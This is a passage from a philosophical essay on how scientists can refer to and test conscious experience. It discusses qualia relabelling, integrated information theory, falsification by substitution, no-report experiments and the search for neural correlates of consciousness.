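The claimed advantage depends on allowing a swap of labels to change the brain's state, which is hard to justify because scientists can identify brain states publicly. If Ana decides that from tomorrow she will use "*b*" for the quale she now calls "*a*", then the next time her brain is in *p*₁, a good enough scanner will still show *p*₁.

Kleiner borrows two readings of the transformation from physics. On the passive reading, the original and transformed pairs are the same situation described with different labels, while on the active reading they are two different situations described with the same labels. His argument for the fifth step relies on the passive reading, on which the transformation only changes labels and so can't matter. But the passive reading no longer fits once the transformation also changes the brain state, because a scanner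 can distinguish the situation with *p*₁ from the one with *p*₂. Changing labels, like changing coordinates in physics, doesn't affect what an instrument records.

The active reading makes sense of the change of brain state. The law implies that if Ana had been experiencing *b* instead of *a*, her brain would have been in *p*₂ instead of *p*₁. But then the pairs are two different situations, and the freedom to rename qualia gives no reason to treat them as equivalent. In Thurstone's model, a scientist can stretch the noise together with the sensations because nobody measures the noise separately, but scientists can measure brain states separately from experiences.

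Suppose Ben has the same quale as Ana in each brain state but chose the opposite labels. In *p*₁ he says "*b*", and the law excludes (*b*, *p*₁), so he appears to refute it. The fifth step was meant to prevent such false refutations. The scientist can fix the problem by rewriting the law in Ben's labels, but the two versions then share only the claim that *p*₁ and *p*₂ go with different qualia, which direct reference had already established.

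The requirement can also fail for reasons unrelated to labels. Suppose that *p*₁ always turns into *p*₂, which then lasts. Ana's reports will be *a*, *b*, *b*, *b*. After a swap they would be *b*, *a*, *a*, *a*, so on Kleiner's recipe *p*₂ would have to turn into *p*₁, which never happens in the brain. Kleiner requires the physical theory to permit the transformed sequence of states, so this law does not qualify as a model of consciousness, even though Ana can rename her qualia as easily as before.

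Kleiner could reply that the two allowed pairs are equivalent only in the sense that both obey the law. That is true, but to find out whether a pair obeys the law, a scientist needs to know which quale Ana calls "*a*", and the formalism does not specify this. If she already knows that Ana is in *p*₁ and assumes the law, she can infer that Ana will say "*a*", which predicts only a label. The symmetry result is mathematically correct, but it does not seem to let her refer to individual qualia in any way that direct reference does not already allow.

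### What a law can add

A law can still help a scientist refer to an experience, in a simpler way than Kleiner proposes. Because brain states are publicly observable, she can use one in a description, such as "the quale that Ana has when her brain is in *p*₁". The description picks out a quale much as astronomers picked out Neptune from its effect on Uranus. It doesn't reveal what the quale is like, and Mary could have used it in her black-and-white room.

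If the law applies to everyone, the scientist can also claim that Ben has the same quale in *p*₁ as Ana does. Relabelling cannot affect this claim because it contains no labels, and she could not express it by listing labels. But she cannot test it by comparing what Ana and Ben say, since each can use either label. She would have to argue that it is the simplest hypothesis, or that it follows from a law that has succeeded elsewhere.

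A law could succeed in new cases by predicting relations between experiences. Suppose a law links the similarity of two hues to the similarity of two patterns of brain activity. A scientist could record the patterns that new hues produce in Ana's brain, predict which hues she will find most alike, and then ask her. The mathematician Jonathan Mason has proposed a theory of this type, which Kleiner reviews. Mason's theory derives relations between experiences from the probabilities of different brain states, using a quantity called expected float entropy. On this theory, if some rearrangement of the brain states leaves all their probabilities unchanged, the derived relations have a matching symmetry, and those relations alone can't determine which quale is which. Kleiner considers the theory fully compatible with direct reference because it doesn't try to explain individual qualia.

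### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, is the fullest attempt so far to describe experiences through a theory. Its defenders hold that an experience is identical to a certain mathematical structure, rather than treating experience as a list of labels to match with brain states. They think a scientist could in principle calculate this structure from the brain.

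IIT starts from five properties that its supporters take to be true of every experience. Ellia and colleagues illustrate them with someone looking at a large, empty, dark screen. The experience is subjective, because it exists for the person having it. It is structured, since it contains many patches of darkness related to one another, and specific, since it is this scene and not another. It is unitary, because the person does not experience the left and right halves separately. It is definite, because it includes some things and leaves out others, such as whatever is behind the person's head.

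They then look for a physical counterpart of each property. They count something as physical if it can affect other things and be affected by them. To find the counterpart, a scientist would manipulate and observe a network of neurons to establish what each subset's present state implies about the network's past and future. Suppose two neurons each copy what the other did a moment earlier, and both are now active. The activity of neuron 1 implies that neuron 2 was active a moment ago and will be active a moment from now. In IIT, such a combination of a cause and an effect is a distinction. Neuron 2 has its own distinction, with a cause and an effect in neuron 1. In larger networks the causes and effects of different subsets overlap, and these overlaps are the relations.

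The distinctions and relations together make up the network's cause–effect structure. A separate quantity, Φ (phi), measures how irreducible that structure is, meaning how much of it would be lost if the network consisted of independent parts. According to Kleiner's summary, the theory's calculation is supposed to identify which parts of a system are conscious, what they are conscious of, and how conscious they are. In the theory, the structure describes what they are conscious of, and Φ measures how conscious they are.

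The best-developed example of content is the feeling that space is extended. Ellia and colleagues describe an empty visual field as countless "spots" of every shape and size, related in four ways. Every spot overlaps itself (reflexivity) and partly overlaps others (connection). Connected spots join to make larger ones (fusion), and spots contain and lie within other spots (inclusion). According to Ellia and colleagues, the cause–effect structure of a grid of neurons connected to their neighbours has counterparts for all four relations, but the structure of a randomly connected network does not. They locate such grids mainly in the back of the cortex. The account requires only that the neurons be ready to switch on or off, not that they be firing, so it also covers someone looking at a blank screen.

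As evidence, they cite patients with damage to visual areas of the cortex. After a severe stroke, a patient can lose half of space in imagination as well as in sight. Some patients do not notice that anything is missing, presumably because they do not experience an empty region where something ought to be. This is good evidence that people need these areas to experience space. It is weaker evidence for the identity IIT proposes, because someone who thinks experience depends on what the neurons compute would also expect damage to remove part of that experience.

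### The Rosetta Stone problem

Suppose a scientist could calculate the cause–effect structure of Ana's brain while she looked at the green light. The scientist would have a huge array of distinctions and relations, but would still have to work out that it was an experience of green. According to Kleiner's paper on Newman's problem, Chalmers called this the Rosetta Stone problem of IIT in a 2023 talk. The Rosetta Stone helped scholars learn to read Egyptian hieroglyphs because it carried the same decree in Greek. The scientist needs something similar to translate the mathematical structure into a description of experience.

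Kleiner thinks IIT provides the mathematics without interpreting it in terms of experience. If supporters claim only that some relations among the features of Ana's experience have the calculated structure, then Newman's objection applies, and the claim implies nothing beyond how many features there are. Kleiner's condition, that a feature of experience must change when the relation does, would give the claim more content, but researchers would still have to identify that feature.

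The account of space is a partial translation. Ellia and colleagues match "inclusion" in the structure with one patch of the visual field lying inside another, which readers recognise from their own experience. They could do this because they began with the experience and then looked for a structure that fitted it. A scientist studying a bat's experience would have to start with the structure, and would have no independent description of the experience to compare it with.

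Even for the human experience of space, the translation leaves some choices open. In a uniform row of neurons, each connected to its neighbours, reversing the order preserves all four relations, so the structure does not determine which end corresponds to the left of Ana's visual field. Supporters of IIT could say that left and right differ only through their relations to other things, such as the feeling of one's own hands, which a larger structure would include. That may be right about left and right, but a similar answer for green would commit them to the view that a quale consists entirely of its relations.

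Kleiner also asks why IIT uses the mathematics it does. In the 2014 version of the theory, each elementary part of an experience corresponds to two probability distributions, one over causes and one over effects, and a number for its intensity. The distance between two such objects could represent how similar two experiences are. But Kleiner sees no obvious reason in experience itself why a simpler kind of space would not work, and the details of the theory's calculations depend on this choice.

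The theory is also hard to apply in practice, because a network of 8 neurons has 255 subsets to examine and one of 40 neurons has about a trillion. Experimenters therefore use approximations such as the perturbational complexity index, which coarsely measures how varied and how unified the brain's response to a disturbance is. It can help them decide whether a sleeping or anaesthetised person is conscious. But this single number isn't enough to tell whether the person is experiencing green, so the problem of translation has hardly arisen in the laboratory yet.

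### Predictions and inferred experiences

Even with a translation, the scientist would have to check the theory's description against Ana's experience, to which the scientist has no access. Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, analyse how she can test the theory indirectly. She collects data on Ana's brain and on Ana's reports or other behaviour. She uses the theory to predict Ana's experience from the brain data, and she infers Ana's experience from the reports. The theory fails the test if the inferred experience is not among those it predicts. For example, if the theory predicts that Ana sees a dog but Ana says that she sees a cat, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

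Kleiner and Hoel argue that this procedure leads to trouble if the two sets of data are independent, meaning that the internal data could change while the reports stay the same. Their proof uses what they call a substitution. Suppose the theory predicts from Ana's brain that she sees a cat, and she says "cat". Suppose we then replace her with a system that gives the same reports but has different insides, chosen so that the theory predicts an experience incompatible with seeing a cat. Since the reports are the same, the scientist again infers a cat. If that inference is right, the prediction must be wrong.

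If a theory predicts different experiences for different internal data, a suitable substitute exists for every possible report. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that, for any such theory, either every inference from reports is mistaken or the theory is already false.

One of Kleiner and Hoel's examples comes from artificial neural networks. In a recurrent network, signals can travel in loops, while in a feedforward network they pass only from input to output. Engineers can "unfold" a recurrent network into a feedforward one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The two networks' "reports" are then identical, but IIT assigns some consciousness to the recurrent network and none to the feedforward one. Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this case against IIT in 2019. Kleiner and Hoel reply, in effect, that the problem is not specific to IIT, because anyone could build similar substitutes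 to challenge other theories, for example with a computer program that imitates a person's answers.

A theorist could avoid substitution by making predictions depend on the same facts as reports. On the crudest such theory, Ana sees a cat if and only if she says she does. The theory's predictions then always match what experimenters infer from her reports, and Kleiner and Hoel show that this makes the theory unfalsifiable. They put behaviourist theories in this group and, arguably, global workspace theory. On global workspace theory, a person is conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many processes, including speech, to use it.

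The conclusion that an unfolded network refutes IIT holds only if scientists treat the same words as equally good evidence whatever produces them, and most would not. A scientist who trusts Ana's "cat" need not trust a computer program that prints "cat", because she trusts Ana partly for being a human like herself. Her inference then uses some information about what is inside the system, so the two sets of data are not fully independent. She could therefore keep trusting Ana's reports without accepting the conclusion about IIT.

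This defence, however, requires the scientist to decide which systems' reports to trust. For that she needs a view about which internal features matter to consciousness, which is part of what theories such as IIT are meant to provide. She can defer the question by studying only healthy adults, whose reports everyone agrees to trust, but then she learns little about whether the theory is right about infants, animals or machines.

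The argument also has some force within a single species. Ana's brain differs from Ben's in many ways that do not affect whether they say "cat". If a theory assigns them different experiences because of one of these differences, their reports can't show whether the theory is right.

### Including the report in the theory

Kleiner (2024), in *Mathematical Approaches in the Scientific Study of Consciousness*, counts at least 39 published scientific theories of consciousness and attributes much of the variety to the lack of constraints on proposing one. One constraint he suggests is that a theory must explain "why measures measure what they measure". If scientists test a theory with verbal reports, it should explain how a person's reports come to reflect the experience the theory attributes to her.

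Kleiner thinks that virtually no existing theory does this. IIT gives a precise account of how experience relates to a physical system, but the formal theory does not explain how Ana comes to say "green" when she has the corresponding structure. Global workspace theory sketches how conscious information reaches speech, but he considers the sketch too general to count as an explanation, partly because the theory does not yet specify what qualifies as a workspace.

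The gap in IIT is related to a point Kleiner had made earlier, that the theory leaves the laws of physics unchanged. The neurons that make Ana say "green" therefore behave the same way whatever experience IIT assigns to her. Kleiner asks what a scientist learns about IIT from scans and reports that physics already determines. Kobi Kremnizer and André Ranchin have proposed a modification that avoids this problem, in which the integrated information of a quantum system affects how quickly its state collapses into a definite one. A laboratory could in principle detect this effect.

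Changing physics seems a drastic remedy. If an experience is identical to a cause–effect structure, as Ellia and colleagues hold, it consists of the causal powers of Ana's neurons and doesn't need to act on them from outside. But they would still have to explain why Ana's reports depend on the whole structure rather than only on the neurons that drive her speech. The unfolded network gives the same answers with a different structure, so reports need not depend on the whole structure.

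Unlike these theories, Thurstone's model has a rule that leads from sensations to answers, though on a small scale. A scientist can use it to derive what Ana will say from what she feels. The model does not cover the brain, but the scientist could combine it with a theory that does. Suppose a brain theory predicts from Ana's scans that A and B are 1.0 noise unit apart for her. The equal-noise model then predicts that she will choose A on 76 per cent of trials. If she chooses it on 60 per cent, the distance implied by her choices is only about 0.4, and either the brain theory or the model of her choices is wrong. The scientist can test the model of choices separately, with a third stimulus, before concluding that the brain theory is wrong.

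## What neural correlates of experience can establish

Few experimenters have a theory that explains every step from a brain state to Ana's answer. Most start with her answer instead. They sort her scans by what she reported, look for activity that differs between the groups, and call it a neural correlate of her experience. That name may be wrong, because the activity might come from the act of reporting, or it might correlate with the light or the word rather than with Ana's quale. Even if it does correlate with her quale, it may not explain why she has that experience, or any experience at all.

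### What a report adds to a scan

When Ana presses "seen", she has attended to the patch, kept it in mind, decided what to call it and chosen a key. When she presses "unseen", she also decides and moves a finger, but she has much less to attend to or remember. The two groups of scans therefore differ in attention and memory as well as experience, and the comparison picks up all three. In *A methodological dilemma for investigating consciousness empirically*, the philosopher Tobias Schlicht argues that any activity correlated with a report will include mechanisms for attention, working memory and cognitive access, meaning whatever makes an experience available for thought and speech. He cites Aru and colleagues, who distinguish the neural basis of an experience from the processes that lead up to it and those that follow from it, any of which can show up in a comparison of "seen" and "unseen"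 trials.

Whether the neural activity that comes with cognitive access belongs to the correlate of experience depends partly on one's theory. Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the neural version of global workspace theory with his colleagues, holds that people have no conscious experience without attention, and that experimenters should judge conscious perception by people's reports, preferably on every trial. If he is right, much of this activity belongs to the correlate. Someone who thinks that people experience more than they can report will regard the same activity as a confound. An experiment that collects a report on every trial can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect to find the activity there.

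### Rivalry without reports

In a no-report paradigm, the experimenter infers what people are experiencing from something other than their reports. Frässle and colleagues did this in 2014 with binocular rivalry. They showed one eye a green grating drifting to the left and the other a red grating drifting to the right, so that people saw the two gratings alternately. When people watch a moving pattern, their eyes follow it slowly and then jump back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. The direction of the slow movement therefore indicates which grating they are seeing. Frässle and colleagues also used pupil size as an indicator.

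According to *The No-Report Paradigm*, the researchers first established that the eye movements agreed with people's reports. They then scanned participants in four conditions. Participants saw either real rivalry or a "replay", in which the experimenters changed the picture in both eyes to imitate the switches, and they either reported the switches or only watched. Subtracting replay from rivalry leaves activity specific to rivalry. The researchers did this separately for the reporting and watching conditions and compared the results.

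Frontal activity was lower when people only watched. Frässle and colleagues concluded that frontal areas are involved in introspection and responding, not in the perceptual switches themselves. Later accounts disagree about how large the drop was. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* describes it as "near-total", while Naber, who had worked on the study, and Brascamp describe the activity as "strongly diminished" in their 2015 commentary, *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?*

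Zaretskaya and Narinyan (2014), in *Introspection, attention or awareness?*, found that the places where activity fell in the passive condition only partly overlapped with those identified in earlier rivalry studies. Activity fell most in the left superior and both middle frontal gyri, which are ridges of the frontal cortex, but not significantly at the right superior and right inferior frontal sites that are usually active in rivalry. They also suspected that people who only watched had paid less attention, because activity dropped at several places outside the frontal lobe too, and the pupil measure indicated that each grating stayed visible for longer, as also happens when people stop attending to rivalry. Their criticism of the design seems right to me, because the passive condition removed the report and probably some of the attention with it, so the scans can't separate the two effects.

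The eye movements can stand in for reports only because an experimenter once compared the two, and they don't agree for every display. *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry* reports an experiment with one horizontal and one vertical grating. People's eyes moved in the average of the two directions, although they saw only one direction at a time. Gratings that move in opposite directions, like those of Frässle and colleagues, give much closer agreement. Schlicht worries more generally that the reflex lies outside both voluntary control and experience. Activity that goes with it might therefore support unconscious processing, and the experimenter would have replaced contamination from reporting with contamination from unconscious processing.

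Overgaard and Peter Fazekas objected that people who aren't reporting may still be introspecting, reflecting and associating. Schlicht partially defends the study by arguing that if these activities involve frontal areas, and those areas showed little activity, then people probably did little of this. But this argument treats frontal activity as a sign of introspection, which is part of what the study was supposed to establish.

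### Bored monkeys and inconspicuous switches

*Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?* (Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2014) challenged the conclusion with evidence from monkeys. Electrodes in the cortex pick up activity that a scanner misses, and the researchers could tell from prefrontal recordings what the monkeys were seeing, even though the animals had not been trained to discriminate between the stimuli.

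Ned Block argues in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* that even this would not establish that the prefrontal cortex is part of the neural basis of perception. The monkeys watch gratings for hours and only have to keep their eyes still. If they are at all like us, they may think about upward movement when they see it and about downward movement when they see that, and the electrodes might be recording these thoughts. Block calls this the "bored monkey" problem. Thoughts about other things would not cause it, because they would not vary with what the animal sees. He also warns that brain areas are so interconnected that a sensitive enough method might decode anything from any area.

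His solution is to find a change in experience that prompts no change in thought. In an experiment by Brascamp and colleagues, each eye saw a field of moving dots, and every 300 milliseconds all the dots set off in new random directions. When the two eyes saw dots of different colours, people noticed when the dominant eye changed. When the colours were the same, people could hardly tell a change of dominant eye from the constant changes in the dots' direction. To check that rivalry was still occurring, the researchers gave the two eyes different numbers of dots, and people mostly reported a density that matched one eye rather than a mixture of both.

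The scanner showed prefrontal differences when the dominant eye changed if the colours were different, but not if they were the same. Block takes this as some evidence that prefrontal activity comes from noticing the switch.

But the two conditions also differed in experience. A change from red dots to blue dots is a bigger change in how things look than a change from one random pattern to another, so a region that contributes to experience might respond more to the first. Block grants that the same-colour switches may be too subtle for a scanner to detect and that recordings from the surface of the brain could still show prefrontal differences. He thinks the method matters more than this one result.

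### The same letters, two tasks

Another approach is to keep the report the same and change the task. In *Task requirements affect the neural correlates of consciousness*, Andersen, Vinding and colleagues (2022) flashed pairs of letters for 33 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They set the contrast so that each participant would be right about 75 per cent of the time. Nineteen participants judged whether the letters were identical, as in "RR", and another 17 judged whether they were of the same type, as in "EU" (two vowels) or "SV" (two consonants). After each of up to 800 trials, participants in both groups used the four-point Perceptual Awareness Scale to rate how clearly they had seen the letters.

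Activity did not change with the ratings in the same way in both groups, though it should have if a visual experience of a given clarity had one fixed correlate. Between 100 and 400 milliseconds after the letters appeared, activity in the lateral occipital cortex, a visual area, rose with clearer ratings in the group that compared shapes and fell in the group that classified letters. Between 400 and 700 milliseconds, activity in part of the frontal lobe rose more in the classifying group from "no experience" to "weak glimpse", as Andersen and colleagues had predicted. From "almost clear" to "clear", the difference was reversed, which they had not predicted.

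The researchers conclude that there is probably no single neural correlate of consciousness, and that the correlate depends on the purpose for which people are perceiving. The evidence has some weaknesses. Different people did each task, the classifying task was harder, and the researchers had to discard more than half the trials, mostly because of blinks. The result also shows an effect of the task rather than of reporting, since both groups gave ratings.

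What interests me less than the size of the effect is what it does to the label.

The interpretation assumes that identical letters gave the two groups similar experiences. But people who compare outlines may attend more to edges, as Andersen and colleagues acknowledge, and the letters may then look different to them. If so, the two groups used "almost clear" to rate different experiences, and we would expect their brain activity to differ. We can't tell from the ratings whether this happened or whether a single experience has two correlates.

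### Experiences that nobody can report

Some people with damage to one side of the brain have visual extinction. They can see a single object on either side, but when two objects appear at once, they say they see only the one on the right. Schlicht describes a patient who denied seeing a face on the left in this situation. Scans showed that his fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, was almost as active as when he reported seeing a face.

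Schlicht recounts that in 2007 Block considered three ways to interpret this. The fusiform face area may not be the correlate of seeing a face. Or it may be the core of the correlate, while some other necessary part of the patient's brain had failed. Or the patient may have had an experience of the face that he could not know about, because he could not attend to it. Block favours the last possibility. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is there being something it is like to have an experience, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, action and speech. If a person can have the first without the second, it is not contradictory to say that the patient had an experience he could not know about.

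The patient's denial fits all three interpretations, and asking him again would not help. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme suggests using brain data to decide between them. He proposes that experience is recurrent processing, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. If a scientist found strong recurrent processing of the face, she could conclude that the patient experienced it, whatever he said. This is a theory-mediated description, and it picks out an experience that no label could. But Schlicht objects that several other neural processes are still candidates, and that Dehaene's theory would imply that the same patient did not experience the face. Scientists can check Lamme's law in people who are able to report their experiences, but they need it most for people who aren't.

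### Whether missing reports can rule out a brain area

Researchers also use people's denials of experience to rule out candidates. If an area represents something that people consistently say they don't experience, researchers usually infer that the area is not part of the correlate. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the standard example. In binocular rivalry, its activity follows the images shown to the eyes more closely than the switches in what people report seeing. People say that a very fine grating looks like a plain field, yet it produces aftereffects that depend on its orientation. V1 also represents rapid flicker between colours when people see only one colour.

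Kozuch, in *The received method for ruling out brain areas from being NCC*, thinks that this inference defeats itself. His argument, a little simplified, is:

1. If people consistently deny experiencing what an area represents, the best explanation is that they have no access to its contents.
2. If they have no access to its contents, they will deny experiencing them whether or not the contents are conscious.
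3. So the denials are no evidence that the contents are unconscious.

Kozuch compares the denials with the spots that doctors use to diagnose measles. The spots are evidence because they occur with measles and not otherwise. If they were equally common without measles, a doctor could learn nothing from them. He adds that V1 has few or no direct connections to the prefrontal areas that people seem to need for reporting, which is an independent reason to think its contents are inaccessible.

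People's denials can be some evidence that a brain area contributes nothing to experience, but only by ruling out experiences they could report. Suppose that before any experiments a scientist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an area contributes nothing to experience, a 25 per cent chance that it contributes experiences people can report, and a 25 per cent chance that it contributes experiences they can't. If people consistently deny having any experience from the area, that rules out the reportable experiences, and the probability that it contributes nothing rises from 50 per cent to 50/75, or about 67 per cent. More denials won't raise it further, because they are equally likely under both remaining possibilities. If the scientist had already concluded from the anatomy that the area has no route to reporting, the denials would not have raised the probability at all.

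Kozuch argues that scientists can still rule out a conscious spinal cord, because nothing suggests that it is conscious. V1, by contrast, is part of the cerebral cortex, and some parts of the cortex do produce experience. For areas like V1, he suggests working indirectly, by finding the neural property that comes and goes with experience in areas whose contents people can report, and then checking whether the inaccessible area has it. This would be slow, and the evidence for a general link between the property and experience would come only from the reportable areas, however many there turn out to be.

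All of this assumes that people can have experiences they cannot access. Dennett and others reject this assumption, so for them, ruling out V1 as a neural correlate of experience is as easy as it first seemed.

### Two theories and one experiment

Experimenters are therefore more likely to find frontal activity if they ask for reports. More generally, Yaron and colleagues, who published a database of consciousness experiments called ConTraSt in 2022, found that the choice of method predicted which theory an experiment would support. Researchers had also seldom compared theories. *Comparing theories of consciousness* (Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues, 2021) surveyed publications and found that most focused on a single theory.

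*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Cogitate consortium. Supporters of both theories helped to design it and agreed beforehand on what would count as passing or failing. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. Of the 256 participants, 120 were scanned with fMRI, 102 were in a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

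Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for two rare targets. In some blocks the targets were pictures, so the letters and symbols were irrelevant, and in others the pictures were irrelevant. This design let the researchers study how the brain responded to images that people saw clearly but did not have to respond to.

| What the researchers looked for | Global workspace prediction | IIT prediction | Result |
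|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain carries information about the image | The prefrontal cortex must carry it | The back of the cortex carries it best, and adding prefrontal signals does not help | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably carried the direction a face was pointing; prefrontal signals added nothing |
| How the brain maintains it | Brief prefrontal bursts when the image appears and when it goes | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts |
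| Which areas work together | A brief link between prefrontal and face or object areas, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the image appears | Lasting synchrony between early visual areas and face or object areas | The agreed measure supported neither; a second measure found the prefrontal link, but the link at the back was brief |

The missing prefrontal burst when the image disappeared is a difficulty for global workspace theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that insensitive recordings can't explain it, because other areas responded clearly at that moment and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared. IIT did better at predicting how long activity lasts, though the evidence came from few electrodes. Information about the direction of a face faded after half a second, but IIT predicted that it would last. The lack of lasting synchrony is a bigger problem for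 IIT because, according to the theory, connections among neurons specify what a person experiences.

Neither result refutes a theory outright. Ferrante and colleagues tested where in the brain each theory's supporters expect to find consciousness, but did not measure Φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness. A supporter could change the expected location and keep the theory.

The experiment also has a problem of reference. Ferrante and colleagues describe their first test as decoding conscious content, but they decoded the picture on the screen. They assumed, reasonably, that someone who looks straight at a clear picture of a face sees a face. However, there were no trials on which participants missed the picture, so the analysis can't distinguish an area whose activity depends on seeing the face from one that would process the face even if it went unseen. A failure to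 decode is more informative, because if a sensitive recording from an area shows no trace of which way a face is pointing, that area is a poor candidate for the experience of the face's direction.

The consortium has released its recordings, including a set described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so others can reanalyse them. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, February 2026). Electrodes can reach far more of an animal's brain than of a human's, but the researchers will have to infer what the animals experience because they cannot ask them.

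### Whose green a pattern belongs to

Suppose an experimenter has removed every effect of reporting. She scans Ana and Ben while they look at red and green lights, pools the trials on which they said "green", and compares them with those on which they said "red". Nobody knows that Ben's red and green qualia are swapped relative to Ana's. Activity in one brain region depends on the light, and activity in another depends on the quale. The numbers below are invented.

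| | Ana, "green" | Ana, "red" | Ben, "green" | Ben, "red" | Average, "green" | Average, "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region that follows the light | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Region that follows the quale | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 7 |

The pooled analysis finds only the first region, so the experimenter reports a correlate of the light as the correlate of experiencing green. If Ben's qualia match Ana's, both regions show the difference and the pooled data don't distinguish the two regions. The same limit applies when researchers use data from other people's brains to predict the colour one person is seeing.

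A few people with completely swapped colours, if there are any, would hardly change the averages in a large sample. Small differences matter more, because people disagree about which wavelength looks purely green. A brain region that followed the exact shade each person saw would respond differently to the same wavelength in different people, so pooling by wavelength would blur its response, while the response of a region that followed wavelength would stay sharp. Pooling by wavelength therefore makes regions that follow the light easier to detect than regions that follow the experience, even when nobody's colours are swapped.

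The experimenter could instead let each participant find the light that looks neither bluish nor yellowish to them, and match the scans by that judgement. She would still be assuming that the lights they choose give them all the same quale, but this is a better assumption than that the same wavelength would.

A researcher can separate the light from the experience within one person by holding the light constant while the experience changes, as in binocular rivalry. *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli* describes neurons in monkeys that respond to faces. The activity of many of these neurons followed what the animal was seeing, but the cells also carried information about the image it wasn't seeing. A cell whose activity mostly follows experience can therefore also carry information about something that isn't experienced.

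### Neural relations that mirror experienced ones

The philosophers Sascha Benjamin Fink, Lukas Kob and Holger Lyre propose a further test, a structural constraint on neural correlates. If a set of neural patterns is the correlate of a set of experiences, the relations between the patterns must mirror the relations between the experiences. Suppose Ana rates the difference between red and orange as 1, between orange and green as 3, and between red and green as 4. The corresponding differences between neural patterns are 2, 6 and 8 in one brain area, and 5, 5 and 5 in another. A classification algorithm could tell the colours apart equally well in either area, but only the first area passes the test.

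The constraint can therefore rule out areas that decoding does not rule out. The experimenter can apply it to Ana and Ben separately, without using colour names or comparing the two. But several areas may satisfy it. Models of colour signals early in the visual system already predict people's similarity ratings well, and any later area that copied those signals faithfully would also satisfy the constraint. When the experiences can be relabelled without changing the relations between them, the constraint also does not determine which pattern goes with which quale.

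Whether an area passes depends heavily on how the experimenter measures the difference between patterns. Suppose three neurons fire at rates of 1, 2 and 3 for one colour and 2, 4 and 6 for another. By straight-line distance the patterns differ by √(1 + 4 + 9), or about 3.7. By correlation, a common measure, they don't differ at all, because one is double the other. An experimenter who was free to choose any measure after seeing Ana's ratings could make a great many areas pass. This is a practical form of Newman's problem, and the experimenter can reduce it by fixing the measure in advance, ideally one that reflects a difference the rest of the brain can respond to.

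### Data, hypotheses and correlates proper

Fink's *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* draws two distinctions that clarify what a researcher claims when she reports a neural correlate.

A researcher who reports a neural correlate of an experience may be describing data, in which the activity and the experience occurred together to some degree. Fink notes that such correlations are easy to find, because almost any two variables correlate a little in a finite sample. If a researcher tests 1,000 unrelated measurements at the usual 5 per cent threshold, she should expect about 50 to pass by chance. A report of a neural correlate may instead be a hypothesis that whenever this type of activity occurs under suitable conditions, this type of experience does too. The hypothesis goes beyond any set of scans because it covers brains and occasions that nobody has recorded,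 and unlike the data, it can fail a test.

Fink also separates merely statistical correlates from the correlate proper, which a philosopher could sensibly identify with the experience or treat as what realises it. A statistical correlate might be a cause or an effect of the experience, or a coincidence. The claim that something is a neural correlate, in the sense of the smallest set of neural events sufficient for an experience, is already a hypothesis, and most people who look for such a set hope that it will also be the correlate proper.

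He sorts tests of such hypotheses into four kinds, by whether they use neural data to predict which systems are conscious, when they are conscious, what they are conscious of, or how they experience it. He prefers the last, which he calls How-Tests. A researcher might predict from Ana's scans that a new hue will look closer to yellow than to orange, and then ask her. A correct prediction would be hard to attribute to luck or to the effects of reporting in general, because Ana makes the same kind of report whichever hue she chooses. But a How-Test tests particular mappings between neural relations and experienced ones, and presupposes that such a mapping exists.

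### Whether a correlate explains an experience

Even if an area passes all these tests in Ana, the correlation is compatible with nearly every view of mind and body, which is why Fink calls correlation "metaphysically promiscuous". The activity and the experience might be identical, they might be two properties linked by a law of nature, or they might run in parallel without interacting, as Leibniz thought. Crick and Koch saw this as an advantage, since experimenters could proceed while philosophers debated the question.

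Finding a neural correlate doesn't by itself explain why that activity should feel like anything. Some physicalists think there is nothing to explain, because the experience is identical to the neural activity. In their view, this identity has no further reason, just as there is no reason why water is H₂O. Others think the comparison fails, because chemists can show how the behaviour of H₂O molecules makes water wet and clear, but no one can show how a pattern of firing makes green look as it does. More brain scans won't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the same results.

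A neural pattern that resembles an experience can also seem to explain it when it does not. Fink mentions two proposals about the felt flow of time, one by Francisco Varela and one by Dan Lloyd. Each described neural activity with features like those of the felt present, which seems to stretch a little into the past and the future. The philosopher Rick Grush criticised both, and Fink agrees that the activity in each proposal accounts for this feature but is not the correlate proper, for other reasons.

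In *Apophatic science*, Bridewell and Isaac (2021) make a related point about computer models. A model that fits neural data is a good model of the correlates of consciousness, but the fit does not show that it is a model of consciousness. They cite researchers who reconstructed videos from the brain scans of people watching them, then checked the reconstructions against the videos and not against how the videos looked to the viewers.

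Their remedy is to assume, as a matter of method, that no model is conscious. Each model that reproduces more human behaviour is then evidence that its mechanisms aren't enough for consciousness. This keeps theorists from claiming too much, but the conclusion about each model comes from the assumption and not from anything the model does. If a model did contain everything that consciousness requires, a researcher using this method would still conclude that its mechanisms weren't enough.

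Correlates can help explain narrower facts, such as why orange looks closer to red than to green. If the similarity between the responses that two hues produce in Ana's visual cortex reliably predicts how similar she judges the hues to be, the scientist has some explanation of this relation between Ana's experiences, assuming that she has them.

### What correlates do support

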